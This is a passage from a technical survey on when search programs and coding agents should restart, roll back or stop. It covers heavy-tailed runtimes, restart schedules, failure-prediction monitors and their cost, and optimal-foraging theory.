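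Gomes, Selman and Kautz (1998), in *Boosting Combinatorial Search Through Randomization*, found real programs with this problem. These programs build a solution one choice at a time and backtrack (undo a choice) when they reach a dead end. An unlucky early choice can leave the program searching a huge region that contains no solution. When the researchers made the programs break ties at random, some runs on a 16-team sports schedule took fewer than 200 backtracks, while the median was around 2,000,000. Running times often had a heavy tail, which means that the chance of a run lasting longer than $x$ falls only as a power of $x$:

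$$P(X > x) \approx C\,x^{-\alpha}$$

For a 12-team schedule, $\alpha$ was about 0.7. Of the runs that had already lasted a long time, about 62% would therefore still be going after twice that time. When $\alpha$ is 1 or less, the average running time is infinite. (A real search must end eventually, but too late to matter.)

Restarts remove this tail. If a run finishes before the cutoff with probability $p$, the chance that $k$ runs all fail is $(1-p)^k$, which shrinks exponentially with $k$. On a delivery-planning problem, the original program took 108 minutes. The randomised version, with a cutoff of 16 backtracks, took 95 seconds on average, although fewer than one run in a hundred finished before the cutoff.

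| Cutoff (backtracks) | Runs that succeed | Average backtracks per solution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.003% | 147,816 |
| 16 | 0.9% | 1,861 |
| 250 | 1.8% | 13,456 |
| 16,000 | 14% | 107,611 |
| 128,000 | 32% | 307,550 |

*Delivery-planning problem, from Gomes and colleagues.*

The gains from restarting depend on the problem. On a block-stacking puzzle, Gomes and colleagues found no heavy tail, and restarts only cut the time from 30 minutes to 23. *Counting-Based Search* (2014) reports that on Market Split problems, restarts slowed every search method tested. *The Potential of Restarts for ProbSAT* (2019) reports that most leading solvers for logical constraints nevertheless use restarts.

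### Falling and rising hazard rates

The hazard rate explains why restarts help some programs and hurt others. It is the probability $\lambda_u$ that a run finishes at step $u$, given that it has not finished earlier. A run that has reached step $t$ without finishing will succeed within the next $r$ steps with probability

$$1 - \prod_{u=t+1}^{t+r} (1-\lambda_u)$$

For a fresh run, the same product covers steps 1 to $r$. If the hazard is always 0.1, ten more steps give a 65% chance of success whether the agent continues or restarts. If the hazard is 0.1 for the first ten steps and 0.05 afterwards, an agent at step ten has a 40% chance of success in the next ten steps by continuing and a 65% chance by restarting, so it should restart. If the hazard instead rises from 0.05 to 0.1 after step ten, continuing gives 65% and restarting gives 40%, so the agent should continue.

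A distribution of running times is long-tailed if a run that has lasted long enough will almost certainly last at least another hour, or any other fixed time. *Towards an Understanding of Long-Tailed Runtimes of SLS Algorithms* (2022) proves that restarting at some cutoff time shortens the average running time for any such distribution, under conditions that all the commonly used long-tailed distributions meet.

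The hazard can also fall and then rise. In the first example it is 0.5 in the first hour, zero from the second hour to the 99th, and 1 in the hundredth. A user who has let the program run for 99 hours should let it finish, because one more hour is less than the 2 hours that starting again would take on average.

### Choosing the cutoff

Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman (1993) worked out the best policy when the length of a run is all that anyone can observe. Their results appear in a summary by Kautz, Horvitz and colleagues (2002), in *Dynamic Restart Policies*. If the distribution of running times is known and runs are independent, the best policy uses the same cutoff every time, because a failed run gives no new information about the next one. Let $q(t)$ be the probability that a run finishes by time $t$. With cutoff $T$, the expected time to a solution is

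$$E(T) = \frac{T - \sum_{t<T} q(t)}{q(T)}$$

The numerator is the average length of a run and the denominator is its chance of success. In the example, a cutoff of one hour gives 1/0.5 = 2 hours, and a cutoff of 100 hours gives 50.5 hours. The best cutoff has the lowest $E(T)$.

If the distribution is unknown, Luby and colleagues recommend a universal schedule of run lengths: 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, and so on. After every two runs of one length, the schedule adds a run of twice that length, so it spends about the same total time on runs of each length. Its expected time exceeds that of the best fixed cutoff by at most a logarithmic factor, and no other universal schedule can improve on this bound by more than a constant factor.

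That factor can still be large. The schedule solves the example problem in 2.2 hours on average when the unit is one hour, but takes about 13 hours when the unit is one minute, because it makes many runs that are too short to succeed. Kautz and colleagues note that the loss can reach a factor of a hundred or more in practice.

Restarting works better when the user observes more than the elapsed time. Suppose that six minutes into each run, the user can tell whether it will take 1 hour or 100. Stopping the slow runs at that point reduces the average time from 2 hours to 1.1. Kautz and colleagues prove that, with independent runs and one observation at a fixed time, the best policy either restarts every run before the observation or sets a separate cutoff for each possible result. It abandons a run immediately after the observation if continuing for any length of time would take more time per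 solution gained than starting again.

A solver's early behaviour can sometimes predict whether its run will be long. *A Bayesian Approach to Tackling Hard Computational Problems* (Horvitz, Ruan and colleagues, 2001) used a solver's first 1,000 choices to predict whether its run would take longer than the median. On one puzzle, the predictions were right 96% of the time, compared with 49% for a prediction that ignored the solver's behaviour. With a different solver, the figures were 60% and 52%.

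### When the task itself is hard

These results assume that runs are independent, but runs on the same task share its difficulty. In an example from Kautz and colleagues, each run takes 10 or 100 steps with equal probability, so the solver should restart after 10. But if half of all problems always take 10 steps and the other half always take 100, a solver that restarts after 10 will never solve the second half. Both cases produce the same distribution of running times across a collection of problems, with the same falling hazard after step 10, so a falling hazard measured across many tasks is not enough to justify restarting.

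Coding agents' success rates vary widely between tasks. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, ran an agent eight times on each of 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues with tests. The agent, which used the open model Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded every time on 77 tasks and never on 28. Only 21 tasks had between two and six successes.

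A failed run should lower the agent's estimate of what a restart is worth. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of success on half of its tasks and no chance on the rest. Its first run has a 40% chance of success. If that run fails, the probability that the task is solvable falls to one in six, so a second run has only a 13% chance. If success is worth 100 and a run costs 20, the first run is worthwhile and the second is not. *Restart Policies with Dependence among Runs* (Ruan, Horvitz and Kautz, 2002) uses dynamic programming to find the best policy in such cases. The cutoff, which is how long a run may continue before the agent abandons it, can change from one run to the next as failures accumulate.

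### Restarting on a finite budget

A solver with unlimited time can keep restarting until it succeeds, but an agent has a budget, and every abandoned run uses some of it. If $F(t)$ is the probability that a run succeeds within $t$ calls to the model, then a budget of $B$ calls with a cutoff of $c$ pays for $k$ full runs and a last run of $r$ calls. The chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-F(c))^k\,(1-F(r))$$

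*Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (Jain and Vedam, 2026) uses this formula to prove that no cutoff is best for all distributions. With a budget of 30 calls and a cutoff of 10, an agent can make three short runs instead of one long one. If every run needs exactly 11 calls to succeed, the short runs all fail, while the long run is certain to succeed. If half of all runs succeed on the tenth call and the rest never do, the agent has an 87.5% chance of success with three short runs, but only 50% with one long run. The same construction works for any cutoff that leaves time for at least two full runs.

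An agent can't always tell from the current run whether to restart. Jain and Vedam describe two situations in which an agent has not yet succeeded and has one call left, which it can spend on the current run or on a fresh one. In the first, the current run is certain to succeed on the next call and a fresh run would need more than one, so the agent should continue. In the second, a run succeeds on its first call with probability $p$ or not at all, so the current run can't succeed and the agent should restart. The record of the run can be identical in both. If $p$ is 0.8, any rule based on that record, even one that chooses at random, has a chance of success at least 44 percentage points below that of the best choice in one of the two situations. To do better, the agent needs another observation or knowledge of how long successful runs usually take, because more analysis of the same record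 can't help.

That length differs between models. Jain and Vedam collected five runs of up to 30 calls on each of seven SWE-bench Verified tasks with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They ran the official tests after every action, so they knew when each run first reached a working solution. They then recombined the recorded runs to estimate what would happen if the harness stopped an unsuccessful run after 16 calls and gave the remaining 14 to a fresh one.

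This limit raised Luna's success rate from 82.9% to 85.1% but lowered DeepSeek's from 68.6% to 26.3%. Luna usually succeeded within 12 calls, while DeepSeek often needed more than 20. The universal schedules scored between 46% and 67% with Luna. They scored zero with DeepSeek because none included a run long enough for any of its recorded successes. These results don't contradict the theorem, which concerns the average time to a solution when time is unlimited.

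Even Luna's small gain is doubtful, because it came from a single failed run on a task that the other four runs had solved quickly. On twelve further tasks, the 16-call limit never helped. Luna solved seven of them within 15 calls every time, so the limit made no difference. On the five harder tasks, its only success in 25 runs came at call 23, which the limit would have prevented. All 19 tasks came from one software project, so the effects may differ in size elsewhere. But the loss with DeepSeek is large enough to show that a cutoff chosen for one model can hurt another's performance.

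Restarting loses nothing when a run has already broken down. Jain and Vedam gave Luna 60 calls on four tasks that it had failed to solve in 30. Seventeen of the 20 runs ended early after three invalid tool requests in a row, and none of the 20 reached its first success after call 30. Repeated 30-call runs would have solved an estimated 9%, compared with 5% for single 60-call runs. The whole gain came from using the calls left over when a run ended early.

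### What should survive a restart

A clean restart discards the edited files and the conversation, but a harness can keep either of them. Many agents retry with the failed attempt still in the conversation. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models this as contamination, in which mistakes in the text make further mistakes more likely. The first attempt succeeds with probability $p_0$ and each later one with a lower probability $p_1$, so the chance of success within $K$ attempts is

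$$1 - (1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}$$

In this model, clearing the conversation always helps, because it restores the chance of success to $p_0$. Yang applies the model to a coding agent that solved 76.1% of tasks on the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. Three independent attempts would have solved 98.6%. The model matches the data if $p_1$ is 0.113.

This is weak evidence of contamination, because Yang chose $p_1$ to match the only result the model had to explain. Differences between tasks would explain that result equally well. If the agent always solved 73% of tasks and had an 11% chance per attempt on the others, clean retries would produce the same two success rates. Yang also reports a larger gap between actual and predicted success for an agent whose retries did start afresh. That agent solved 33% of tasks in one attempt and 50% in five, but would have solved 87% in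 five if its attempts had been independent.

Clearing the conversation may not help if the files are still wrong. In another experiment by Jain and Vedam, after Luna made three invalid tool requests in a row, the harness started a new conversation with a short summary of the changed files but left the edits in place. None of the 20 runs succeeded, compared with one of 20 without the reset, and the average run cost 57% more.

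*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the conversation and the files at each step, so an agent can return to any earlier step when it judges that it is stuck. The agent first writes a note about what went wrong, which the system adds to the restored conversation. The researchers compared this with continuing and with restarting from the original files plus a record of earlier failures. They tested all three on MettleBench, their own set of 82 engineering tasks with several requirements each, and on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing set of 89 command-line tasks.

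| Strategy | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 | MettleBench, GPT-5.4 mini | Terminal-Bench 2.0, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 62.2% | 33.7% | 78.7% |
| Restart with a record of failures | 78.0% | 43.1% | 70.8% |
| Return to a chosen step | 87.8% | 51.2% | 83.1% |

*Tasks solved, from Zhuang and colleagues.*

Restarting did better than continuing on MettleBench but worse on Terminal-Bench. In one MettleBench task, the agent had to repair a software library and then catalogue some image files without changing them. It overwrote some of the files and could not recover the originals by continuing. Restarting recovered them but discarded the finished repairs, and none of the 26 restarts produced a complete solution. Returning to the step just before the cataloguing kept the repairs and recovered the images.

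MettleBench favours this kind of recovery, since many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't undo. The comparison also had no limit on steps or tokens. A run ended only when it succeeded or when it failed the same requirement five times in a row, so the table doesn't show which strategy is best for a given number of steps or tokens. The system restores only files in the agent's workspace, so it can't take back an email or undo a change on another company's server.

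Zhuang and colleagues also removed each part of the system in turn. With GPT-5.4 on MettleBench, success fell from 87.8% to 65.9% when the system didn't roll back the conversation, to 51.2% when it left out the note, and to 43.9% when it didn't roll back the files. The last two results are worse than continuing. An agent with an old conversation and newer files is mistaken about the state of its workspace, which probably explains the lowest figure. Zhuang and colleagues set the models to pick the most probable word each time, so an agent without a note would tend to repeat its mistake. The note may matter less for agents that choose words more randomly, since they might avoid the mistake by chance.

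### When to restart, and how far back to go

To find when to restart, Shen and colleagues measured how the chance of success changed during 47 failed runs from the 21 tasks of medium difficulty. They restored the files to their state at many steps, let the agent continue several times from each step, and counted the successes. This took about 331 continuations per failed run, which makes the method useful for research but impractical for an agent to use while working.

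Shen and colleagues defined the restart point as the first step at which a fresh run, using only the remaining budget, had a chance of success at least 10 percentage points higher than continuing. They estimated that restarting there would raise the success rate on these tasks from 44% to 57%, while waiting until the run was almost certainly lost would raise it to 53%. These figures assume that the agent never restarts a run that would have succeeded, which no real agent could guarantee. The researchers also made 240 real restarts at the measured points, on average after seven steps, which succeeded 39% of the time, against 26% for continuing.

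Restarting at the step a language-model judge identified as the first mistake in the record lowered the estimated success rate by 3 to 8 points, depending on which of four judges was used. At about two-thirds of the steps the judges chose, the agent's chance of success had not dropped. Two of the judges, both GPT-6 models, also reported a mistake in eight of ten successful runs, and restarting those runs would have discarded successes.

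The measurements are also relevant to how far back an agent should go. The largest drop in the chance of success usually came early, about 28% of the way through the run, and in 35 of the 47 runs it came no later than the agent's first edit. Often the agent had just read something and settled on a wrong diagnosis. If a test later fails and the agent goes back only to the step before its last edit, it will still have that diagnosis. In 30 of the runs, however, the chance of success declined over many steps, and no single drop accounted for most of the loss. These runs have no obvious step to return to, so the agent may do better to start from the beginning.

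## Do failure alarms improve the results of real coding agents?

A monitor's prediction that a run will fail helps only if the harness acts on it. The harness can end the run to save money, restart it to try to solve the task, or give the remaining tokens to other tasks. A monitor good enough for one of these aims may be useless for another.

### What an alarm is worth

Jain and Vedam work out the value of an alarm that triggers a clean restart. Let $q$ be the probability that the current run would succeed if it continued, and $p$ the probability that a fresh run would succeed with the remaining budget. The monitor raises an alarm in a share $\tau$ of the runs that would fail and a share $\varphi$ of those that would succeed. A correct alarm replaces a certain failure with a chance $p$ of success. A false alarm replaces a certain success with the same chance, which loses $1-p$. The success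 rate therefore changes by

$$(1-q)\,\tau\,p - q\,\varphi\,(1-p)$$

Suppose that half of all runs would succeed, and that the monitor catches 90% of failures and stops 10% of successes. Its accuracy is 90% regardless of $p$, the chance that a fresh run succeeds after an alarm. But the alarms lower the success rate by 5 percentage points at $p = 0$, break even at $p = 0.1$, and raise it by 35 points at $p = 0.8$.

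Most of those 35 points don't depend on the monitor. If fresh runs succeed 80% of the time and current ones 50%, a harness that restarted every run would gain 30 points. The monitor contributes most when the two success rates are equal. If both are 50%, restarting every run gains nothing, while the alarms add 20 points.

If the monitor can't distinguish failing runs from successful ones, $\varphi$ equals $\tau$ and the formula reduces to $\tau(p-q)$, the same as for restarting runs at random. A fresh run has to repeat the earlier work with only the remaining tokens, so $p$ is often below $q$, and the alarms then make results worse.

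Estimating $p$ and $q$ takes many runs of the same task. Jain and Vedam checked what they could conclude from their own records, using five runs for each of 26 combinations of task and model. At six points between the 4th and 24th calls, they compared the runs still in progress with fresh runs that had only the remaining calls. At least one run was still in progress in 103 of these comparisons. They required a 95% chance that every verdict was correct, and could not show that either continuing or restarting was better in any of the 103. This doesn't mean that the choices were equally good, because five runs are too few to tell. With their method, it takes 90 runs without a success to show that the chance of success is below 10%, or 42 if there is only one comparison.

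Even a better monitor could have gained little on these records. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an alarm after 16 calls would not have improved results even if it had caught every failure and stopped no successes, because no recorded run on the tasks with failing runs had succeeded within the 14 calls left for a restart.

### Hard tasks and failing runs

Researchers usually measure a monitor by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Researchers usually calculate AUC on runs pooled from many tasks, which can overstate how well a monitor judges runs.

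Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give the example of an agent that fixed one bug in Django, a web framework, in nine runs out of ten and another in one out of ten. Suppose a monitor ignores the run and reports only the task's failure rate. Of the 100 possible pairs of a successful run and a failed one, it ranks 81 correctly and one wrongly, and ties on the 18 in which both runs come from the same task. Counting each tie as half, its AUC is 0.90, yet on either task alone it is 0.5. In two large collections of runs that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, fewer than 0.07% of the pairs came from the same task, so the pooled AUC measured almost only the ability to tell tasks apart.

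This matters for restarts because a fresh run faces the same task. If an agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest, restarting flagged runs gains nothing, even if the monitor is right about every run. Putting the average success rate of 50% into the formula would wrongly predict a gain of 25 points. Jain and Vedam therefore apply the formula to one task at a time.

Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, tested whether monitors can tell apart runs of the same task. They used 147,002 recorded runs from four combinations of model and harness, and looked mainly at the first 20,000 tokens of each run. In the largest collection, the agent had run a test by then in 88% of runs and had edited code in 33%.

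The simplest monitor used counts of events, such as files opened and errors met. Another was trained only on differences between successful and failed runs of the same task, and a third was a small language model fine-tuned on pairs of such runs. At 20,000 tokens, all of them had a within-task AUC between 0.48 and 0.51. By contrast, predicting the outcome only from how often the agent had solved the task in other runs gave a pooled AUC of 0.97.

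Some evidence appears later in a run. In the largest collection, the AUC within a task rose to 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, but by then only 23% of the runs were still in progress. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found that weak agents' failures are easier to recognise. Across 17 models, the AUC within a task was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Early probes of two models' activations had an average AUC of 0.51, so the savings that Ruan and colleagues got from such probes may partly reflect differences between tasks.

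### Restarting within a fixed budget

Srinivasan and colleagues then used the recorded runs to estimate what restarts would achieve. In the main comparison, each task had a cap of 75,000 tokens. The harness chose about half of the runs, either by the monitor's prediction or at random, and restarted them at 20,000 tokens, leaving 55,000 for each fresh run.

| Harness and model | Continue every run | Restart by prediction | Restart at random |
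|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, Qwen3-Coder | 46.2% | 41.5% | 42.0% |
| SWE-agent, Qwen3.5 | 28.7% | 20.7% | 18.7% |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.5 | 27.2% | 20.2% | 19.4% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.1% | 35.8% | 36.4% |

*Success rates with a cap of 75,000 tokens, from Srinivasan and colleagues.*

With Qwen3.5, restarting the runs that the monitor predicted would fail worked better than restarting runs at random, even though its predictions didn't separate good runs from bad ones on the same task. It worked better because most of the restarted runs were on hard tasks, where restarting reduced the chance of success less. Suppose continuing would solve an easy task 80% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, while a fresh run with the remaining tokens would solve them 50% and 5% of the time. Restarting lowers the chance of success by 30 percentage points on the easy task and 5 on the hard one.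 If a harness has to restart one of them, it loses 17.5 points on average by choosing at random and only 5 by choosing the hard task, though restarting neither would be better still.

Srinivasan and colleagues separated the effect of choosing tasks from that of choosing among runs of the same task. In the setting where prediction helped most, the choice of tasks accounted for 1.75 points of the 1.98-point gain. In the other two settings, the same tendency to select hard tasks made prediction slightly worse than chance. This can happen when easy tasks need so few tokens that a restarted run can still finish, so restarting them loses little.

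They repeated the comparison with four caps and seven thresholds for restarting, which gave 224 restart policies across the four settings. Continuing beat 216 of them, solving either more tasks without using more tokens or as many tasks with fewer tokens, and it tied with seven. The remaining policy solved 0.003 percentage points more tasks than continuing but used slightly more tokens.

The evidence is narrower than the count of 216 suggests, because 105 of the comparisons that continuing won used caps of 30,000 or 50,000 tokens, which seldom left enough for a fresh run to finish. But continuing also won 111 of the 112 comparisons at the two higher caps. With SWE-agent and a cap of 75,000 tokens, continuing used 68,100 tokens per run on average, while restarting based on a prediction used 69,900 and solved far fewer tasks. The results apply to clean restarts at 20,000 tokens, so they don't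 rule out gains from later alarms or from restarts that keep some of the work.

### Restarting with the old edits

In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) tested a system that does both. Its monitor, FailFast, is a small language model that reads the task description and the agent's last eight steps. They trained it on the final results of runs and on how many required tests each intermediate patch passed. The training also compared successful and failed runs of the same task at similar stages. FailFast raises no alarm in the first 20 steps.

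After an alarm, RestartSmart starts a new conversation from the original files. It offers the previous run's edits as a patch that the agent can inspect, apply and remove, and warns that the edits may be wrong. Jain and Vedam's unsuccessful resets instead left the old edits in the files.

The main test used 500 runs of Qwen3.6-27B on tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues set the monitor to stop about 25% of the runs that would have succeeded. It stopped 194 runs, of which 114 would have failed and 80 would have succeeded.

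| After an alarm | Failures rescued (of 114) | Successes lost (of 80) | Success rate | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean restart | 23 | 22 | 66.8% | 18% |
| Restart with the old edits available | 33 | 7 | 71.8% | 44% |

*Without alarms, the success rate was 66.6%. Counts calculated from the rates that Wang and colleagues report.*

Clean restarts barely raised the success rate, in line with what Srinivasan and colleagues found, because the monitor had mostly caught failures on tasks that the agent would fail again. Restarts solved only 20% of the tasks on which the alarm was right, compared with 73% of those on which it was wrong. If they had succeeded at the usual rate of 66.6%, the alarms would have raised the success rate by almost 10 points.

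Restarts with access to the old edits solved the task in 25 more runs than clean restarts did. Ten of these were additional rescues, and the other 15 were successes that a clean restart would have lost. The edits therefore helped mainly by limiting the damage from false alarms, probably because many runs that were about to succeed already contained much of the fix. After an alarm, the harness also lets the run continue until it has made an edit and then gone five steps without another. When the harness stopped runs immediately, the share it lost of runs that would otherwise have succeeded rose from 9% to 19%.

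The other two models gained less. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 48.2% to as much as 52.2%, and Gemma4-31B from 62.2% to 65.2%. All three models did significantly better than without alarms, but only Qwen3.6-27B did significantly better than with clean restarts.

These results are consistent with the finding that continuing is better within a fixed budget. RestartSmart gives each restarted run a new budget, so it used 44% more tokens to gain 5.2 points. Wang and colleagues did not test whether using the extra tokens another way would have solved as many tasks.

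### Stopping to save money

Ending a run that would have failed saves the rest of its cost, whether the task was too hard or that particular run went wrong. A monitor can therefore save money even if it can't distinguish failing runs from successful runs of the same task. Srinivasan and colleagues object that if a monitor only detects hard tasks, the harness could reject them before starting and save the first 20,000 tokens as well. FailFast does seem to use information from the run itself. With false alarms limited to 15%, it detected 58% of Qwen3.6-27B's failures, compared with 45% when the recent steps were left out of its input.

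With false alarms limited to 5%, stopping flagged runs without restarting them saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of the tokens across four models. The saving was largest for Qwen3.6-27B, which used about 16% fewer tokens per solved task after accounting for the successes it lost. A rule based only on the number of steps lost as many successes and saved about 7%.

Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *StopLoss*, include the price of monitoring in the calculation. Suppose that stopping runs early saves a share $g$ of the cost of running the agent, that the monitor's checks add a share $m$ of that cost, and that the harness loses a share $r$ of the successes. The cost per solved task is then multiplied by

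$$\frac{1-g+m}{1-r}$$

so it falls only if $g$ is greater than $m + r$.

Their monitor, StopLoss, combines five small language models trained on finished runs. It reads the agent's last three steps, first at step 5 and then every three steps. They compared it with larger general-purpose models that read the same steps and estimated the chance of failure. The tests used SWE-bench Verified and three projects from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark.

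| Benchmark and agent | Cost per solved task with StopLoss | Successes kept | Failures stopped | Cost per solved task with the cheapest judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, GPT-5.6 Luna | −4.5% | 99.0% | 5.0% | +8.4% |
| Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.2% | 100% | 0% | +10.3% |
| Pro, GPT-5.6 Luna | −24.2% | 72.2% | 43.5% | 0.0% |
| Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −30.6% | 91.6% | 19.8% | −29.0% |

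*Changes are relative to letting every run finish, from Liang and colleagues. "Successes kept" and "failures stopped" refer to StopLoss.*

The large judges often cost more than they saved. On Verified, the GPT-5.6 Luna runs cost \$28.44. Checking them cost \$33.20 with GPT-5.6 Sol and \$0.44 with StopLoss. On the Claude Sonnet runs from Verified, Claude Opus 5 predicted failure better than any other monitor in the study. Stopping the runs it flagged saved 16% of the running cost and lost 4.3% of the successes, but its checks added 45% to the running cost, so the cost per solved task rose by 35%. If the checks had been free, the cost per solved task would have fallen by about 12%. On Pro, where Claude Sonnet's runs cost more, all three Claude judges saved money.

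StopLoss's savings are uneven. In the Verified tests it stopped only six failing runs of GPT-5.6 Luna and none of Claude Sonnet 4.6, so for Sonnet it only added the cost of its checks. Liang and colleagues set its threshold to stop at most 5% of successful runs, but on Pro it stopped 28% of GPT-5.6 Luna's successful runs. They had chosen the threshold on other tasks, and successful runs face more checks on Pro than on Verified because they are longer.

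A lower cost per solved task doesn't always leave the user better off. For GPT-5.6 Luna on Verified, StopLoss saved about \$1.55 in total but lost three successful fixes, a saving of about 50 cents per lost fix. A user who needed those bugs fixed would probably rather pay the 50 cents. But a fix cost only about 9 cents on average, so a user with plenty of similar bugs could spend the \$1.55 on fixing about 17 others. Cost per solved task is therefore the right measure for a user with more tasks than the budget covers, but not for one who needs particular tasks done.

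The harness could also save money by ending successful runs sooner. *Termination Lag* (Cim, Topcu and Kandemir, 2026) tested every patch that coding agents produced during their runs. In successful runs, the median share of steps that came after the first correct patch ranged from 35% to 60%, depending on the model and benchmark. Those figures are an upper limit on the savings, because an agent can't see the official tests and needs some of those steps to check its work. Continuing also carries a risk, because in 1% to 8% of the runs that reached a correct patch, the agent later broke it and failed.

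### Moving the budget to other tasks

When the budget covers many tasks, recognising the hard ones is useful in itself. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested this with recorded runs of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 500 tasks and a shared budget of 2 million tokens. Their method takes another model's success rate on each task as its first estimate of the chance of success, and updates that estimate after every run. It chooses what to run next by Thompson sampling. For each unsolved task, it randomly draws a plausible chance of success from the current estimate, then runs the task with the highest drawn chance per token.

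This method solved 162 tasks on average, compared with 53 for taking the tasks in turn. A method given the model's true success rates solved 173. Ranking the tasks in advance by the other model's results solved 167, so updating the estimates didn't help at this budget. All three methods had an advantage over taking tasks in turn, because they were also given each task's average token use from the recorded runs. A harness facing new tasks would have to estimate that too. On another collection, where the borrowed success rates came from a less similar setting, the method did worse with them, solving 46 tasks compared with 53 without.

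Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then tested a second model on 250 of the tasks, adding a monitor that could stop a run after five turns. The combination solved on average 0.6 to 4.2 fewer tasks than moving the budget alone, depending on the budget, though these differences could be due to chance. Stopping runs without choosing among tasks solved 17 to 49 fewer.

In simulations of monitors of different quality, stopping runs began to help once the monitor's within-task AUC reached about 0.84 with a budget of 10 million tokens, or about 0.93 with 5 million. The early monitors actually tested reached only 0.50 to 0.55. On the collection with the less similar setting, even a perfect monitor didn't help at budgets of up to 10 million tokens. A small budget probably goes mostly to tasks that the agent nearly always solves, which leaves few failing runs to stop.

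## When should an agent leave a subtask that still yields something?

Some subtasks yield results gradually, unlike repairing a single bug, which either works or doesn't. An agent collecting facts for a report, or clearing a long list of compiler warnings, gains something from almost every step, though usually less as it goes on. If it stays until the subtask yields nothing, it gives up better returns elsewhere. Ecologists have studied the same decision in animals that feed at scattered sites, such as a bird that feeds at one bush and then has to fly to the next. They call each site a patch, which here doesn't mean a change to code.

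### The marginal value theorem

The ecologist Eric Charnov worked out the best time to leave in 1976. Let $g(t)$ be the food that an animal gains in its first $t$ minutes in a patch, and let $\tau$ be the travel time to the next one. Each visit yields $g(t)$ and takes $t+\tau$ minutes, so the animal's long-run rate of gain is

$$R(t) = \frac{g(t)}{t+\tau}$$

This rate is highest where its derivative is zero, which requires $g'(t)(t+\tau) = g(t)$. Dividing by $t+\tau$ gives the marginal value theorem:

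$$g'(t^*) = \frac{g(t^*)}{t^*+\tau}$$

The left side is the marginal rate, which is what the patch yields at that moment. The right side is the overall rate, including travel. Staying raises the overall rate as long as the marginal rate is higher, and lowers it once the marginal rate falls below it.

Suppose $g(t) = \sqrt{t}$. The condition becomes $t + \tau = 2t$, so the best length of stay equals the travel time. If travel takes 4 minutes, the animal should stay for 4 minutes and collect 2 units of food, which averages 0.25 units a minute including travel. If travel takes 16 minutes, it should stay for 16.

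It is easy to use the patch's average yield by mistake and stay too long. The average is 0.5 a minute after 4 minutes and doesn't fall to 0.25 until minute 16. An animal that waited until then would earn 0.2 a minute, a fifth less than it could. A smaller error, such as staying for 8 minutes instead of 4, loses only 6%.

When patches differ, the animal should leave each one when its marginal rate of gain falls to the same level. Suppose half of the patches yield $2\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ minutes, the other half yield $\sqrt{t}$, and travel between patches takes 4 minutes. The best stays are 6.4 minutes in a rich patch and 1.6 in a poor one. If every patch were poor, the best stay would be 4 minutes, so an agent can't decide how long to spend on a subtask without knowing what the others offer.

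The theorem depends on strong assumptions. *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues, 2025) lists the conditions on $g$, which must be smooth and predictable, start at zero, rise at first and eventually slow down. The animal must also know the environment, and there must always be another patch, so that a single long-run rate measures the value of a minute.

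### When finds arrive at random

Berries and facts usually turn up one at a time, and a forager often can't tell at first whether a patch is rich. Allan Oaten argued in 1977 that models that include this randomness can give qualitatively different results from models that assume smooth gains. Green's *Bayesian birds* works through a simple case, in which a predator searches a patch until it has covered the whole patch or decided that the patch isn't very good.

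Suppose that a forager makes finds at random, averaging 2 an hour in rich patches and 0.5 in poor ones. The two kinds of patch are equally common, and the forager can average 1 find an hour elsewhere. Each find multiplies the odds that the patch is rich by 4, and each minute without one lowers them by about 2.5%. With no finds, the expected rate falls to 1 an hour after 28 minutes. But if the forager finds something at minute 20, it takes another 63 minutes without a find for the expected rate to fall to 1. A find is therefore a reason to stay longer, and time without one is evidence that the patch is poor.

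Leaving as soon as the expected rate drops to the rate elsewhere is still too hasty. Suppose the next hour has a 0.3 chance of producing a find worth 1. A find would show that the patch will yield 1 in each of the following two hours, and no find would show that it is empty. The forager can earn 0.5 an hour elsewhere. The next hour is worth only 0.3 on average, but a forager that stays, and leaves if the hour is dry, gains 0.9 in an average of 1.6 hours. That is 0.56 an hour, so it should stay. Olsson and Holmgren (2000), in *Optimal Bayesian foraging policies and prey population dynamics*, make this point about prey that occur in clumps. The forager should leave when the potential rate of gain, rather than the current one, falls to the best long-run rate. (The potential rate has the same logic as a Gittins index, with time as the cost.)

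If all patches are alike, a find is a reason to leave rather than stay, because it tells the forager nothing new about the patch and leaves less food behind. In *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging*, Kilpatrick and El Hady (2026) calculated when leaving after a fixed number of finds is better than leaving after a fixed time without one. The fixed number was better until rich patches started about 24% above the average and poor ones 24% below it, after which the time limit was better. With identical patches, the best fixed number earned 99.9% as much as a forager that knew each patch's type, but this fell to 27% when patches differed most. The best time limit earned about 89% throughout. By the same reasoning, an agent that searches sources of very uneven quality should limit the time since its last useful result rather than take a fixed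 number of results from each source.

Even an ideal forager has to work out what kind of patch it is in, so it stays too long in poor patches and leaves rich ones too early compared with a forager that already knows. Olsson (2006), in *Bayesian foraging with only two patch types*, found that both errors grow when the forager needs a high rate of gain to stay, because it then leaves before it has learned much.

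### Over-staying in people and animals

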